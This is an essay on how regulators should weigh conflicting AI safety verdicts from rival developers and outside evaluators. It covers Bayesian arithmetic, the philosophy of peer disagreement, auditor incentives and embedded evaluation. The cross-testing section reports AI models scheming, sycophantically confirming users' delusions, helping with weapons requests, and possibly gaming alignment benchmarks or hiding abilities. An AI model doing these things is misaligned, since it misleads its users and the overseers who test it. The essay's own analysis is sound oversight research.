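Suppose developers A and B and the assessor all start out thinking there is a 30% chance that a model is unsafe. Each developer tests the model and judges it "safe" or "unsafe". Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A finds the model safe and B finds it unsafe.

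A credence of 30% corresponds to odds of 3/7. Each verdict is four times as likely if it is true as if it is false, so it divides or multiplies the odds by four:

A after its own test: 3/7 ÷ 4 = 3/28, or about 10%

B after its own test: 3/7 × 4 = 12/7, or about 63%

Anyone who knows both verdicts: 3/7 ÷ 4 × 4 = 3/7, or 30%

When A and B learn of each other's verdicts, A's credence rises by 20 points and B's falls by 33. The assessor hears both verdicts at once, and its credence does not change. The three revise by different amounts but reach the same figure because they end up with the same evidence.

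If A and B had split the difference between 10% and 63%, they would both have estimated about 36%. They would then have disagreed with the assessor despite having the same evidence.

An assessor can also go wrong by asking the developers for their credences too late. Suppose it starts at 10% instead of 30% and asks only after the developers have compared results. Both report 30%. If it mistakes these reports for separate findings that each raised the risk from 10% to 30%, it will calculate a combined risk of 62%. But the developers' original verdicts cancel out, so it should have stayed at 10%. An assessor should therefore ask each developer for the verdict it reached before it heard the other's.

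### What the result depends on

The three reach the same figure because of several assumptions:

- They all start with the same credence.
- They agree that each verdict is right 80% of the time, and still agree after the verdicts conflict.
- Each developer is as likely to pass an unsafe model as to flag a safe one.
- Each verdict conveys everything relevant that the developer learned, and the developers report honestly.

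If the assessor starts at 10% and the developers at 30%, each will end where it started, however long they discuss the verdicts.

The result also depends on how common each type of error is. Suppose each developer catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flags only 5% of safe ones. False alarms are then much rarer than misses, so the conflicting verdicts no longer cancel out, and everyone should end up with a 59% probability that the model is unsafe.

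Even if A and B sometimes make the same mistake, their conflicting verdicts cancel out, provided that they share mistakes equally often on safe and unsafe models. This is because A is still as likely to be wrong when B is right as B is to be wrong when A is right.

None of these assumptions involves a stake, so a stake can affect the result only indirectly, for example by making a developer's verdict less reliable or its report less honest. Philosophers disagree most about the second assumption, which requires A to keep trusting B's verdicts as much as its own after B contradicts A.

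### Treating oneself as an instrument

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen defends that assumption with the independence principle, the rule he applied to the restaurant bill. Under this principle, a person deciding how far to move towards someone else's opinion must judge its reliability without relying on the reasoning behind their own opinion.

Christensen (2016) illustrates the need for it with a logic puzzle in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*. Alison learns from a perfectly reliable source that Karla went to a party if and only if Kayla did not, and that either Kayla went or Layla and Lola both did. She correctly concludes that if Layla didn't go, neither did Karla. Her friend Ben, who is at least as good at such puzzles, accepts both facts but doubts her conclusion. Alison could argue that her conclusion follows from the facts, so Ben must be wrong.

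Her argument is valid and nobody questions its premises, so she could use it to dismiss Ben however reliable he was. Christensen thinks that would be irrational, because Ben's doubt is a reason to question the argument itself. A drawback of the principle is that it bars Alison from using her argument to dismiss Ben even though she happened to be right. *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) describes the general puzzle that people in her position seem to ignore part of their evidence whether they revise their view or keep it.

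In the worked example, A may not conclude that B's testers must have made a mistake just because A's own tests show the model to be safe. A may still point out that B tested an outdated version. An assessor that has not yet formed an opinion automatically complies with the principle, because it has no reasoning of its own to set aside.

White, in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), asks whether people should treat their own opinions and other people's as an onlooker would, like readings from two thermometers. If they should, nobody could reasonably trust their own conviction over someone else's unless they already had reason to think themselves more reliable. White argues on probabilistic grounds that this result may be less bad than it seems.

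Christensen turns the comparison into a rule, which he calls the Simple Thermometer Model. Someone who gets evidence about their own reliability should adopt the credence they would have if they set their reasoning aside but remembered what they concluded and how reliable they are. For example, Carmen solves the party puzzle and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes people get such puzzles wrong 20% of the time. Christensen thinks she should be about 80% confident in her answer, even if it seems obvious to her.

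Chaturvedi and Kashyap, in *Conciliation without Command*, compare two cases. In the first, Gargi, an expert logician, is 90% sure of a result, and an equally good colleague is only 10% sure. In the second, she has no colleague but learns that she took a drug that leaves her right only half the time. They think Gargi should lower her confidence to 50% in both cases. They conclude that she should revise because of the evidence about her reliability, and not because she owes her colleague anything. A colleague who died before Gargi began work could provide the same evidence. By this reasoning, A should take account of B's report even if B never intended A to read it, and the assessor can use the report in the same way.

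### A third party who has read the evidence

Christensen describes a case in which a third party should reach a different conclusion from someone involved in the disagreement. Two peers, Right and Wrong, study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 20% in some claim. Right arrives at 20% and Wrong at 80%. Christensen thinks Right should move to about 50% after learning Wrong's opinion, but that an equally able third party who has studied the evidence and heard both opinions should end up below 50%.

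The third party has worked out that the evidence supports 20%, and then finds that one peer agrees and one disagrees. Right, who also reached 20%, has found only that one peer disagrees. She cannot count her own opinion as support, because remembering her conclusion does not check her reasoning. If the third party simply averaged the three estimates of 20%, 20% and 80%, it would end at 40%.

The third party ends with a lower estimate than Right because it knows of three readings of the evidence, while Right knows of only two. Neutrality has little to do with the difference. If the third party told Right and Wrong its conclusion, they would have the same three readings and the same reason to move to 40%.

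The third party must also be able to evaluate the evidence. Christensen notes that it might regard Right and Wrong as so much more expert than itself that it should rely on their opinions alone. It would then have no reason to prefer 20% to 80%, and would return to about 50%.

### Whether the parties may trust themselves more

The philosopher David Enoch rejects the comparison with instruments. He argues that people cannot step outside their own point of view, even when judging how reliable someone else is. Lee, in *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide*, explains the argument with two friends who taste a café's mousse and disagree about whether the chocolate is Guanaja or Caraïbe. To judge his friend's reliability, the one who tastes Guanaja has to rely largely on his own view of how often the friend has been right. As he sees it, the friend is wrong this time, so he has some reason to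 trust the friend less. His reason is that the mousse contains Guanaja, not merely that they disagree.

Ralph Wedgwood likewise thinks people may give their own intuitions a special trust that they cannot give to anyone else's. Croce observes in *The Epistemology of Disagreement* that such views legitimise an egocentric bias.

Lee then considers an assessor who has not tasted the mousse but asks both friends about it. Their reports conflict, and the assessor trusts them equally and has no reason to side with either. If Enoch is right, A could reasonably stay near 10% and B near 63%, while the assessor would have to remain at 30%. This is the most direct argument that assessors and parties should revise differently.

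But the argument leads to the same absurd result as Elga's horse-race example, this time for both parties. Two developers who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will disagree on 32 of every 100 models, and each will be wrong on 16 of those. If A grades B's verdicts by comparing them with its own, it will count all 32 disagreements as B's errors and rate B as only 68% reliable. If B does the same, it will rate A at 68%, so each will conclude that it is the better judge even though they are equally reliable.

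Lee similarly objects that people know they make mistakes and can see that the other person has just as much reason to demote them. Machuca adds that people cannot do without their own point of view, but that this does not make it reliable. These objections seem strong enough to show that A should give B's verdict real weight.

The assessor does not need to settle this question, since even on Enoch's view an onlooker with no evidence of its own has no reason to side with A or B. If A keeps its estimate at 10% after hearing B's verdict, A is either exercising a right to trust itself or making a mistake. Either way, A's persistence gives the assessor no further evidence that the model is safe.

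### What only the parties know

A party sometimes has a better reason to stand firm. Christensen varies his restaurant example so that the diner works on paper, checks her answer several times with a reliable calculator and gets $43 every time. Her friend, who seems to have been just as careful, announces $45. Two people who had really been that careful would almost never disagree, so something odd must have happened. One of them may be joking, drugged or only pretending to check.

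The diner can rule out most of these explanations for herself but not for her friend, so she may remain confident in $43. Her reasoning satisfies the independence principle because it does not depend on the sum. She could have decided to respond this way before she saw the bill.

This advantage almost disappears in the original example, where both friends did the sum once in their heads. An ordinary slip is by far the most likely explanation for their disagreement, and the diner has no special way of knowing that she didn't make it. Safety assessments seem closer to this case. Even if developer A knows that its own staff were sober and sincere, its prompts or scoring rules could still explain the conflict.

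A may still have good private reasons to think that its own verdict in this case is 95% reliable. If so, after hearing B's verdict, A should put the risk at about 8%, while an assessor who rates both verdicts at 80% should stay at 30%. They differ because A has evidence that the assessor lacks, and A could close the gap by sharing its test logs.

### When the evidence permits more than one answer

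A and B might disagree without either having made a mistake. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can support more than one credence, while defenders of the uniqueness thesis say it supports exactly one. Machuca reports that most philosophers who favour revising one's view when peers disagree accept uniqueness. But Chaturvedi and Kashyap point out that Elga, who named the equal weight view, explicitly denied relying on uniqueness.

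Permissivists often explain such differences by people's standards of evidence or starting probabilities. For example, A and B might have the same test results. A regards a hundred failed attempts to elicit a dangerous ability as strong evidence that the model lacks it, while B thinks such tests often miss abilities that a determined attacker would find. If no further evidence favours either standard, a permissivist could call both conclusions reasonable.

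Machuca argues that this does not help an outsider who has not yet formed a view. If the outsider believes that the evidence supports both opinions equally well, choosing one would be arbitrary, so the outsider should suspend judgement. He thinks A and B should do the same once they recognise their situation.

A permissivist could reply that the assessor has standards of its own, and that following them is not arbitrary. That may be a good answer for a private person, but it is risky for a public body, because if every figure between 10% and 63% were reasonable, officials could pick whichever suited the decision they already wanted. Suspending judgement does not solve the problem either, because the regulator must still permit the release or forbid it.

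A regulator can limit this freedom by publishing its starting credence and its rules for weighing tests before it sees any results for the model. It could then reject A's conclusion without calling A unreasonable. This matters under laws such as California's SB 53, which protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

### An assessor with results of its own

An assessor that runs its own tests is no longer an onlooker. As Lee points out, if the person who consulted the two friends tastes the mousse and forms an opinion, she becomes a party to the disagreement.

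Suppose the assessor in the worked example runs a test that is right 70% of the time, and the result is "unsafe". This raises the assessor's odds from 3/7 to 1, which is a 50% risk. The developers' verdicts still cancel out, so the assessor should stay at 50% after hearing them. A and B should also move to 50% if they trust the test as much as the assessor does.

The assessor might instead reason that the model is unsafe, so A was wrong and its verdict deserves no weight. It would then combine its own result with B's verdict alone and put the risk at 80%. But it would be using its own result twice, first to raise the risk and then to dismiss the main evidence against it. Under the independence principle, the assessor may not take the second step. It may still discount A's verdict for some other reason, such as a fault it finds in A's logs.

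Such an error could be hard to correct, because US courts usually defer to an agency's factual findings. A regulator that dismissed A in this way might never have to justify the difference between 50% and 80%.

### Interests other than money

An assessor can have a stake without selling anything. For example, a new finding could embarrass a regulator that has approved an earlier version of the model, promised ministers a thriving AI industry or warned the public about the company.

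The regulator should revise its view by the same rules, but it should rate its own judgement differently. Christensen gives the example of a forecaster who is planning a picnic for the next day and puts the chance of rain at 60%. She then learns that wishful thinking often distorts her forecasts, so she should raise her estimate. A regulator that hopes to approve a model should likewise treat its own favourable verdict as weaker evidence than it seems.

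Machuca discusses research on the bias blind spot, people's tendency to think that others are more prone to bias than they are. A regulator is therefore a poor judge of its own neutrality. It could ask an outside body to check whether its past errors mostly favoured one company or one kind of decision.

### Neutral is not the same as expert

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists bias as only one of the factors that affect how likely someone is to be right. A judge chosen by lottery might have no stake in a dispute between A and B but be unable to interpret their test results.

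In the worked example, the weight of the assessor's own reading depends on how often such readings are right. The figures below assume that A says "safe", B says "unsafe" and the assessor reads the evidence as "unsafe".

| How often the assessor's readings are right | Its final credence that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 79% |

Impartiality helps only if it makes the assessor more accurate. Even a completely impartial assessor should ignore its own judgment if that judgment is no better than chance.

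Assessors may also find it hard to tell how expert they are. Machuca cites a 1999 study by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, in which the people who did worst on tests greatly overestimated how well they had done. Seeing other people's better work did not help them correct their estimates. The best performers tended to underestimate themselves compared with others, but improved their estimates after seeing others' work. A regulator should therefore give its staff calibration questions like Cooke's rather than trust its own impression of their expertise.

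A developer's tester may have a large stake and still be the best available judge of a narrow technical question. If the assessor ignored everyone with a stake, it would lose much of the field's expertise. It can keep the tester's evidence and, if it has reason to suspect bias, give less weight to the tester's verdict.

### Duties that do not concern belief

Even if A, B and the assessor should all put the risk at 30%, they may have different duties to other people. A and B may keep arguing for their original verdicts. Jon Matheson, whose views Syndicate's symposium discusses, holds that people can research a claim and defend it in public without being justified in believing it. He also cites psychological research suggesting that groups investigate questions more successfully when their members hold conflicting beliefs.

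Machuca replies in the same symposium that the people in those studies had probably not suspended judgement, so the benefit may depend on sincere disagreement. Either way, if a regulator pressed A and B to agree, each might have less reason to look for faults in the other's work. The regulator could instead let them argue their cases and ask each separately for its honest credence. It should publish only a figure it believes, because other people will rely on that figure.

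Peter (2012) argues in *The Procedural Epistemic Value of Deliberation* that good deliberation is valuable partly because the participants are accountable to one another, and not only because it may lead them to more accurate beliefs. Chaturvedi and Kashyap deny that such accountability explains why peers should revise their beliefs, but accept that people who deliberate together may have procedural duties to each other.

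An example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall shows the difference between evidence and a claim on someone. If a stranger is standing on your foot, you can point out that pain is bad, but you also have the standing to demand that the stranger move. A company facing restrictions has a similar claim on the regulator, so the regulator should let A reply to B's evidence even if the reply is almost certain not to change the regulator's estimate.

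Marušić and White, in *Disagreement and alienation*, argue that people engaged in a shared inquiry must answer to each other, and that this prevents them from treating each other's conflicting judgements as evidence in the dispute. If two engineers on the same team disagree, they should argue about the tests instead of averaging their opinions. Competing companies do not usually share an inquiry, though they might if they investigated a model together. An assessor outside the inquiry could still treat the participants' verdicts as evidence.

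The assessor also has to answer to the users, potential victims and companies it acts for. Most of them cannot see all the evidence, so the assessor needs reasons that others can check. These may be fewer than the reasons it has for its own belief.

Croce describes philosophers who defend standing firm by appealing to insights that people cannot communicate. An experienced tester at the regulator may suspect, without being able to say why, that a model is hiding an ability. If that tester's hunches have usually been right, colleagues may reasonably raise their estimate from 30% to 50%. But because A cannot answer a hunch and a court cannot review one, the regulator should turn it into a test that A could repeat, or at least publish the tester's track record. If evidence such as a working method of attack is too dangerous to publish, the regulator can let an independent reviewer examine it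 and report publicly on whether it supports the decision.

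## Whether rival developers' claims are independent and candid

Most of the calculations so far assume that developers A and B make mistakes independently and report what they believe. But real developers share methods, benchmarks, staff and outside evaluators, so their errors may coincide. They also have money and reputations at stake, so their reports may not be candid.

### How many experts two developers amount to

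Statisticians can express the cost of shared errors as an effective number of experts. For n equally accurate experts:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. Averaging four independent experts' estimates cuts the variance, or average squared error, to a quarter. If their errors are correlated, averaging helps only as much as it would with a smaller number of independent experts, called the effective number.

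Two experts whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.1 independent experts. Adding more experts with the same correlation hardly helps, since ten are equivalent to 1.2 independent experts and no number of them can be equivalent to more than 1.25.

An assessor could estimate r with calibration questions like Cooke's. Suppose A's and B's testers each get 20 out of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will get about 4 of the same questions wrong. If they both get the same 17 wrong, r is about 0.8.

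Shared errors also hide uncertainty, because they do not widen the gap between two estimates. Suppose the estimates of companies like A and B typically differ by a factor of ten. If the companies' errors are independent, the geometric midpoint will typically be off by a factor of about 3. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.8, the midpoint will typically be off by a factor of about 30, because each company must be making much larger errors, mostly shared with the other. The midpoint of A's 1% and B's 10% is 3.2%. A typical error in either direction would put the true risk near 1% or 10% if the errors are independent, but near 0.1% or 50% if r is 0.8.

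Developers can easily make the same errors because they often use the same public benchmarks, hire from the same small group of researchers and invite the same evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that nobody has settled how to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models to game them. If A and B both relied on such a benchmark, both could be far too confident, and their disagreement would not reveal it.

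The standards body that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are planning could make their safety assessments less independent, because every company that used its shared tests would miss the same dangers those tests missed. A regulator could require a core set of common tests and also ask each company to design some of its own.

### Whether followers add evidence

The same problem arises when other organisations take sides. Suppose an insurer that has not tested A's model endorses A's claim that the model is safe. On Goldman's analysis, the endorsement adds no evidence if the insurer would have agreed with A whether or not A was right. The philosopher David Coady replied that this principle is not true in general, and offered a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side.

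A follower can add evidence by choosing whom to follow. Suppose the assessor thinks A is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right 60% of the time. If the assessor initially gave the model a 50% chance of being safe, A's verdict of "safe" raises that to 75%. Suppose also that the insurer can tell good judges from poor ones 80% of the time, and relies only on those it considers good. Its endorsement of A raises the chance that A is a good judge to 80%, and the chance that the model is safe to 84%.

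Goldman's principle still holds for an assessor that already knows how reliable A is, because such an assessor learns nothing new from the insurer's choice. The principle also holds for organisations that merely copy the insurer.

Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades to identify an important truth behind Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people sensibly follow earlier verdicts instead of their own evidence. Suppose evaluators publish verdicts one after another, each using a test that is right 70% of the time. The first two find a model safe. The third evaluator's test suggests that it is unsafe, but two results outweigh one, so the third also says "safe". Every later evaluator faces the same two results and also says "safe", whatever their own test shows. A hundred endorsements would then justify only 84% confidence, the same as the first two. Evaluators can prevent this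 by publishing their own test results as well as their overall verdicts.

### Claims against interest

Even if A and B make their errors independently, their claims may deserve different weights. Suppose an assessor initially thinks a model is 30% likely to be unsafe. Both developers want it released, perhaps because they sell products built on it. Each would say "safe" of 95% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones, so each would say "unsafe" of 40% of unsafe models but only 5% of safe ones.

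A says "safe" and B says "unsafe". A's statement is 60/95, or about 0.63, times as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is safe. B's is 40/5, or 8, times as likely. The assessor's odds become:

3/7 × 0.63 × 8 ≈ 2.2, or a probability of about 68%

B's warning carries much more weight because B rarely raises a false alarm. A would probably have said "safe" in any case, so its statement alone would have lowered the assessor's credence only from 30% to 21%.

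Similarly, US federal courts can admit an unavailable witness's earlier statement if it was so damaging to the witness's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

The calculation changes if B benefits from warning that a model is unsafe. B might want publicity for its own caution or want the regulator to burden a rival. Suppose B is as eager to warn as A is to reassure, so that it says "unsafe" about 95% of unsafe models and 60% of safe ones. The two statements then cancel out exactly, and the assessor's estimate returns to 30%.

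Usually the assessor will not know which kind of company B is, and even a slight suspicion matters.

| Chance that B is eager to warn | Credence that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 68% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 100% | 30% |

The credence falls quickly because B's warning is strong evidence only if B rarely raises false alarms. With a 10% chance that B is eager to warn, the expected false alarm rate more than doubles, from 5% to over 10%.

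An assessor should therefore ask what a company lost by giving a warning. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, it gave up sales, which is some evidence that it believed its own warning. It also gained a great deal of attention, which sceptics thought was its aim. Warning about a competitor's model costs a company much less and can damage the competitor, which may face lawsuits if it releases the model after a written warning and something goes wrong. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops models, has said the liability in such a case "would be enormous", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026).

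*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that few people really trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. An assessor that discounted every claim equally would lose the most informative ones. It is strong evidence when a company known for issuing warnings calls a model safe, or when one known for playing down risks calls a model dangerous.

### What economists conclude about interested advice

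These calculations treat each company's habits as fixed. Economists have also studied how interested parties behave when they know a decision-maker is trying to see through them.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a sceptical listener can sometimes learn everything a single interested party knows. In their model, the party can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Suppose A has tested its safeguard against ten kinds of attack. If the safeguard stopped all ten, A will say so. If it stopped nine, A will disclose that too, because otherwise the assessor might think it stopped eight or fewer. The same reasoning applies to eight, seven and so on, until only a company whose safeguard failed every time has nothing to gain by disclosing its result. The assessor should therefore assume the worst about any result A leaves out.

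To do this, the assessor has to know what A wants and which results A has. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can help an assessor that knows neither. If every mistaken decision would hurt at least one party that has the relevant facts, that party will reveal them. This condition often fails in AI because B usually cannot see A's test logs, and both companies may prefer to hide a fact that would lead to stricter rules for the whole industry.

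Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2001) studied experts who know everything relevant and can say whatever they like without penalty. A decision-maker gains nothing by consulting two such experts if they lean the same way. Consulting both always helps if they lean in opposite directions, and letting them rebut each other can sometimes bring out the whole truth. In the worked example above, two developers with the same leaning both provided information only because each had run its own tests. If A and B both want a model released and have seen the same data, the assessor should not treat B's agreement as a check on A.

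Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) considered the effort it takes to find evidence. A neutral investigator who finds one strong argument for release and one against it may leave the decision unchanged, and so look the same as an investigator who did no work. This makes it hard to reward neutral investigators for effort based on the decisions that follow. Two advocates paid to argue opposite sides have a clear reason to search, but each may conceal whatever hurts its own side.

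Together these models suggest that the regulator could give B's testers access to A's AI system, reward them for every failure that someone else can reproduce, and let A reply. The regulator would also have to punish concealment and keep some testers of its own, because A and B would both have reason to ignore a weakness their systems share.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

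In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something close to this, but without a regulator or rewards. Each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

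OpenAI's results did not favour its own models throughout:

- The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of o3.
- They were generally worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.
- On questions designed to provoke false answers, they refused to answer as many as 70%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements.
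- In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall. Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on than with it off.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* summarises Anthropic's side of the tests. Neither company's models appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including requests about drug synthesis and biological weapons. The Claude models were more cautious, but they too were often sycophantic, agreeing with users too readily, and sometimes confirmed users' delusions.

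The two companies reached similar views of o3 using different tests. This is better evidence than two runs of the same test, because a fault in one company's tests need not affect the other's.

The refusal results show how a conflict could have arisen. Two developers could agree on every measurement and still rank the models differently if one worried most about false statements and the other about unhelpful answers. The first would prefer a model that often refuses, and the second would prefer one that attempts an answer.

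Other differences came from the tests themselves. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models did as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. In another set of tests, OpenAI gave the Claude models prompts that people had already found to work against particular OpenAI models. This could make Claude look safer than it was, because nobody had searched for Claude's own weaknesses. OpenAI warned against treating such results as exact comparisons.

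The exercise is mildly encouraging evidence of candour. OpenAI published results in which a competitor beat it, and accepted that Anthropic had found faults in its models. But each company knew the other was about to publish findings about it, so both had a reason to be gentle. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by then, so it could present several of the faults as problems it had since reduced.

The exercise could not have settled a dispute over whether the risk of harm was 1% or 10%, because OpenAI looked at what models might try to do in deliberately difficult situations and did not estimate how likely harm was in real use. The exercise also covered only models that were already public, but a regulator most needs a second opinion before release.

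OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have tested each other's AI again. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in 2026 that they had come close to a further agreement. Ehsan, relying on a summary of that report, writes that they began drawing up contracts but abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

Ehsan suggests some obstacles to any such deal. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A company that agrees to testing also creates a written record of known risks, which a competitor can avoid by refusing. A legal requirement would remove that last disadvantage by applying to everyone. But Ehsan warns that if two dominant companies certified each other, the main effect might be to make it harder for smaller companies to compete.

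### An experiment with pollution auditors

If companies will not test each other, a regulator can require them to hire outsiders. The best evidence on how much the outsiders' independence matters comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan.

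Gujarat already required certain industrial plants to have an annual pollution audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to divide 473 plants randomly into two groups for two years. One group kept the old system, while the researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

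Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

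On these numbers, if auditors under the old system never failed a plant that obeyed the limit, they must have passed about 88% of the plants that broke it. A plant that obeyed the limit was then only 1.1 times as likely to pass as one that broke it, so a pass was almost worthless as evidence of compliance.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much each contributed. But reports improved once the incentives changed, which shows that the auditors could measure pollution properly.

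### How developers choose and pay their evaluators

AI evaluation in late 2026 looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Most private AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Often the developer |
| Who repeats the measurements | Nobody routinely | Independent technical staff | Nobody routinely |
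| Is pay linked to accuracy? | No | Yes, in the second year | No |

In September 2026 Anthropic announced Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator is an outside team that works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

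Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better but says neither is available yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has a second commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

None of this shows that Accenture will mislead anyone. It is a large firm with a reputation to protect, and many of Gujarat's auditors were probably easier to replace. But if developer A produces a favourable report from an evaluator it chose and paid, an assessor should give that report less weight than an equally favourable one from an evaluator that developer B chose.

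A regulator could copy much of the Gujarat design. It could charge developers a fee, pay evaluators from the pooled fees, and pick each model's evaluator at random from an approved list. A second evaluator could repeat a randomly chosen tenth of the tests.

Assigning evaluators at random and repeating their tests would help less with AI than with pollution, for two reasons. Few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, so a random draw may have few to choose from. Honest evaluators may also disagree about what a test result means for real use, whereas a pollution reading has a fairly clear right answer. Repeating the tests would therefore catch false scores much more reliably than biased conclusions.

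### What evaluators may publish

A developer can also influence an evaluation by controlling what becomes public. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that in private talks both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared evaluators might reveal trade secrets.

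Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that the companies gave a milder account. According to Anthropic, evaluators it already knows choose what to publish, but it keeps a right to check and approve what new firms write until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports, and said evaluators may tell readers when it has made substantial cuts.

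One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets and might make the evaluations of the two companies more independent. But it would also prevent anyone outside government from examining both companies from the inside in the same period, which is what an assessor with conflicting reports would most want.

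*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms of agreements that OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

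Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

The right to mention a cut is valuable because, as Milgrom and Roberts argued, an assessor can draw conclusions from a gap only if it knows the gap is there. But the assessor should not always assume the worst, because a company may have innocent reasons for secrecy. Suppose OpenAI would remove 30% of harmless details to protect trade secrets, and 60% of damaging ones. A damaging detail would then be twice as likely to be cut as a harmless one. A cut would therefore be a reason to ask for the material in confidence, but weak grounds for restricting a model.

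### Proposals for frontier AI auditing

Some researchers want to replace such private bargains with a profession of independent auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these auditors verify developers' safety and security claims with deep access to confidential information. They would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety.

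The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more confidential material and depend less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. A regulator should therefore not treat a first-level audit of A's model as proof of A's honesty.

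To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Suppose each auditor passes 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, so a pass is three times as likely for a safe model, as in the earlier example. If a company hired three such auditors, whose errors were independent, and published only the best report, it would get at least one pass for 99.9% of safe models and 66% of unsafe ones. A published pass would then be only 1.5 times as likely for a safe model. An assessor could prevent this by requiring companies to register every audit before it begins.

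Brundage and colleagues also want a body to audit the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The US Congress created that board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and the public learned how badly its auditor had failed.

Many of the proposal's contributors come from organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could gain work and influence if governments adopted the proposal. That is a reason to check their claims about how much auditing can achieve, though the case for disclosing financial ties hardly depends on who makes it.

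Cotra raises the more basic problem that auditors need definite claims to verify, and AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of their models. An auditor could confirm that A ran every test it described and still not know whether the tests justify a risk estimate of 1%. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that people can develop standards from it. In the meantime, audits could at least establish which facts A and B have reported accurately.

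### The dispute over evaluators' own ties

Evaluators who take no money from developers may still have close ties to them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes criticism of METR, which had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An employee had also left Anthropic to work at METR.

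METR has said it takes no funding from leading AI companies, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials replied that AI research has always been a small community and former employees are well suited to evaluate models.

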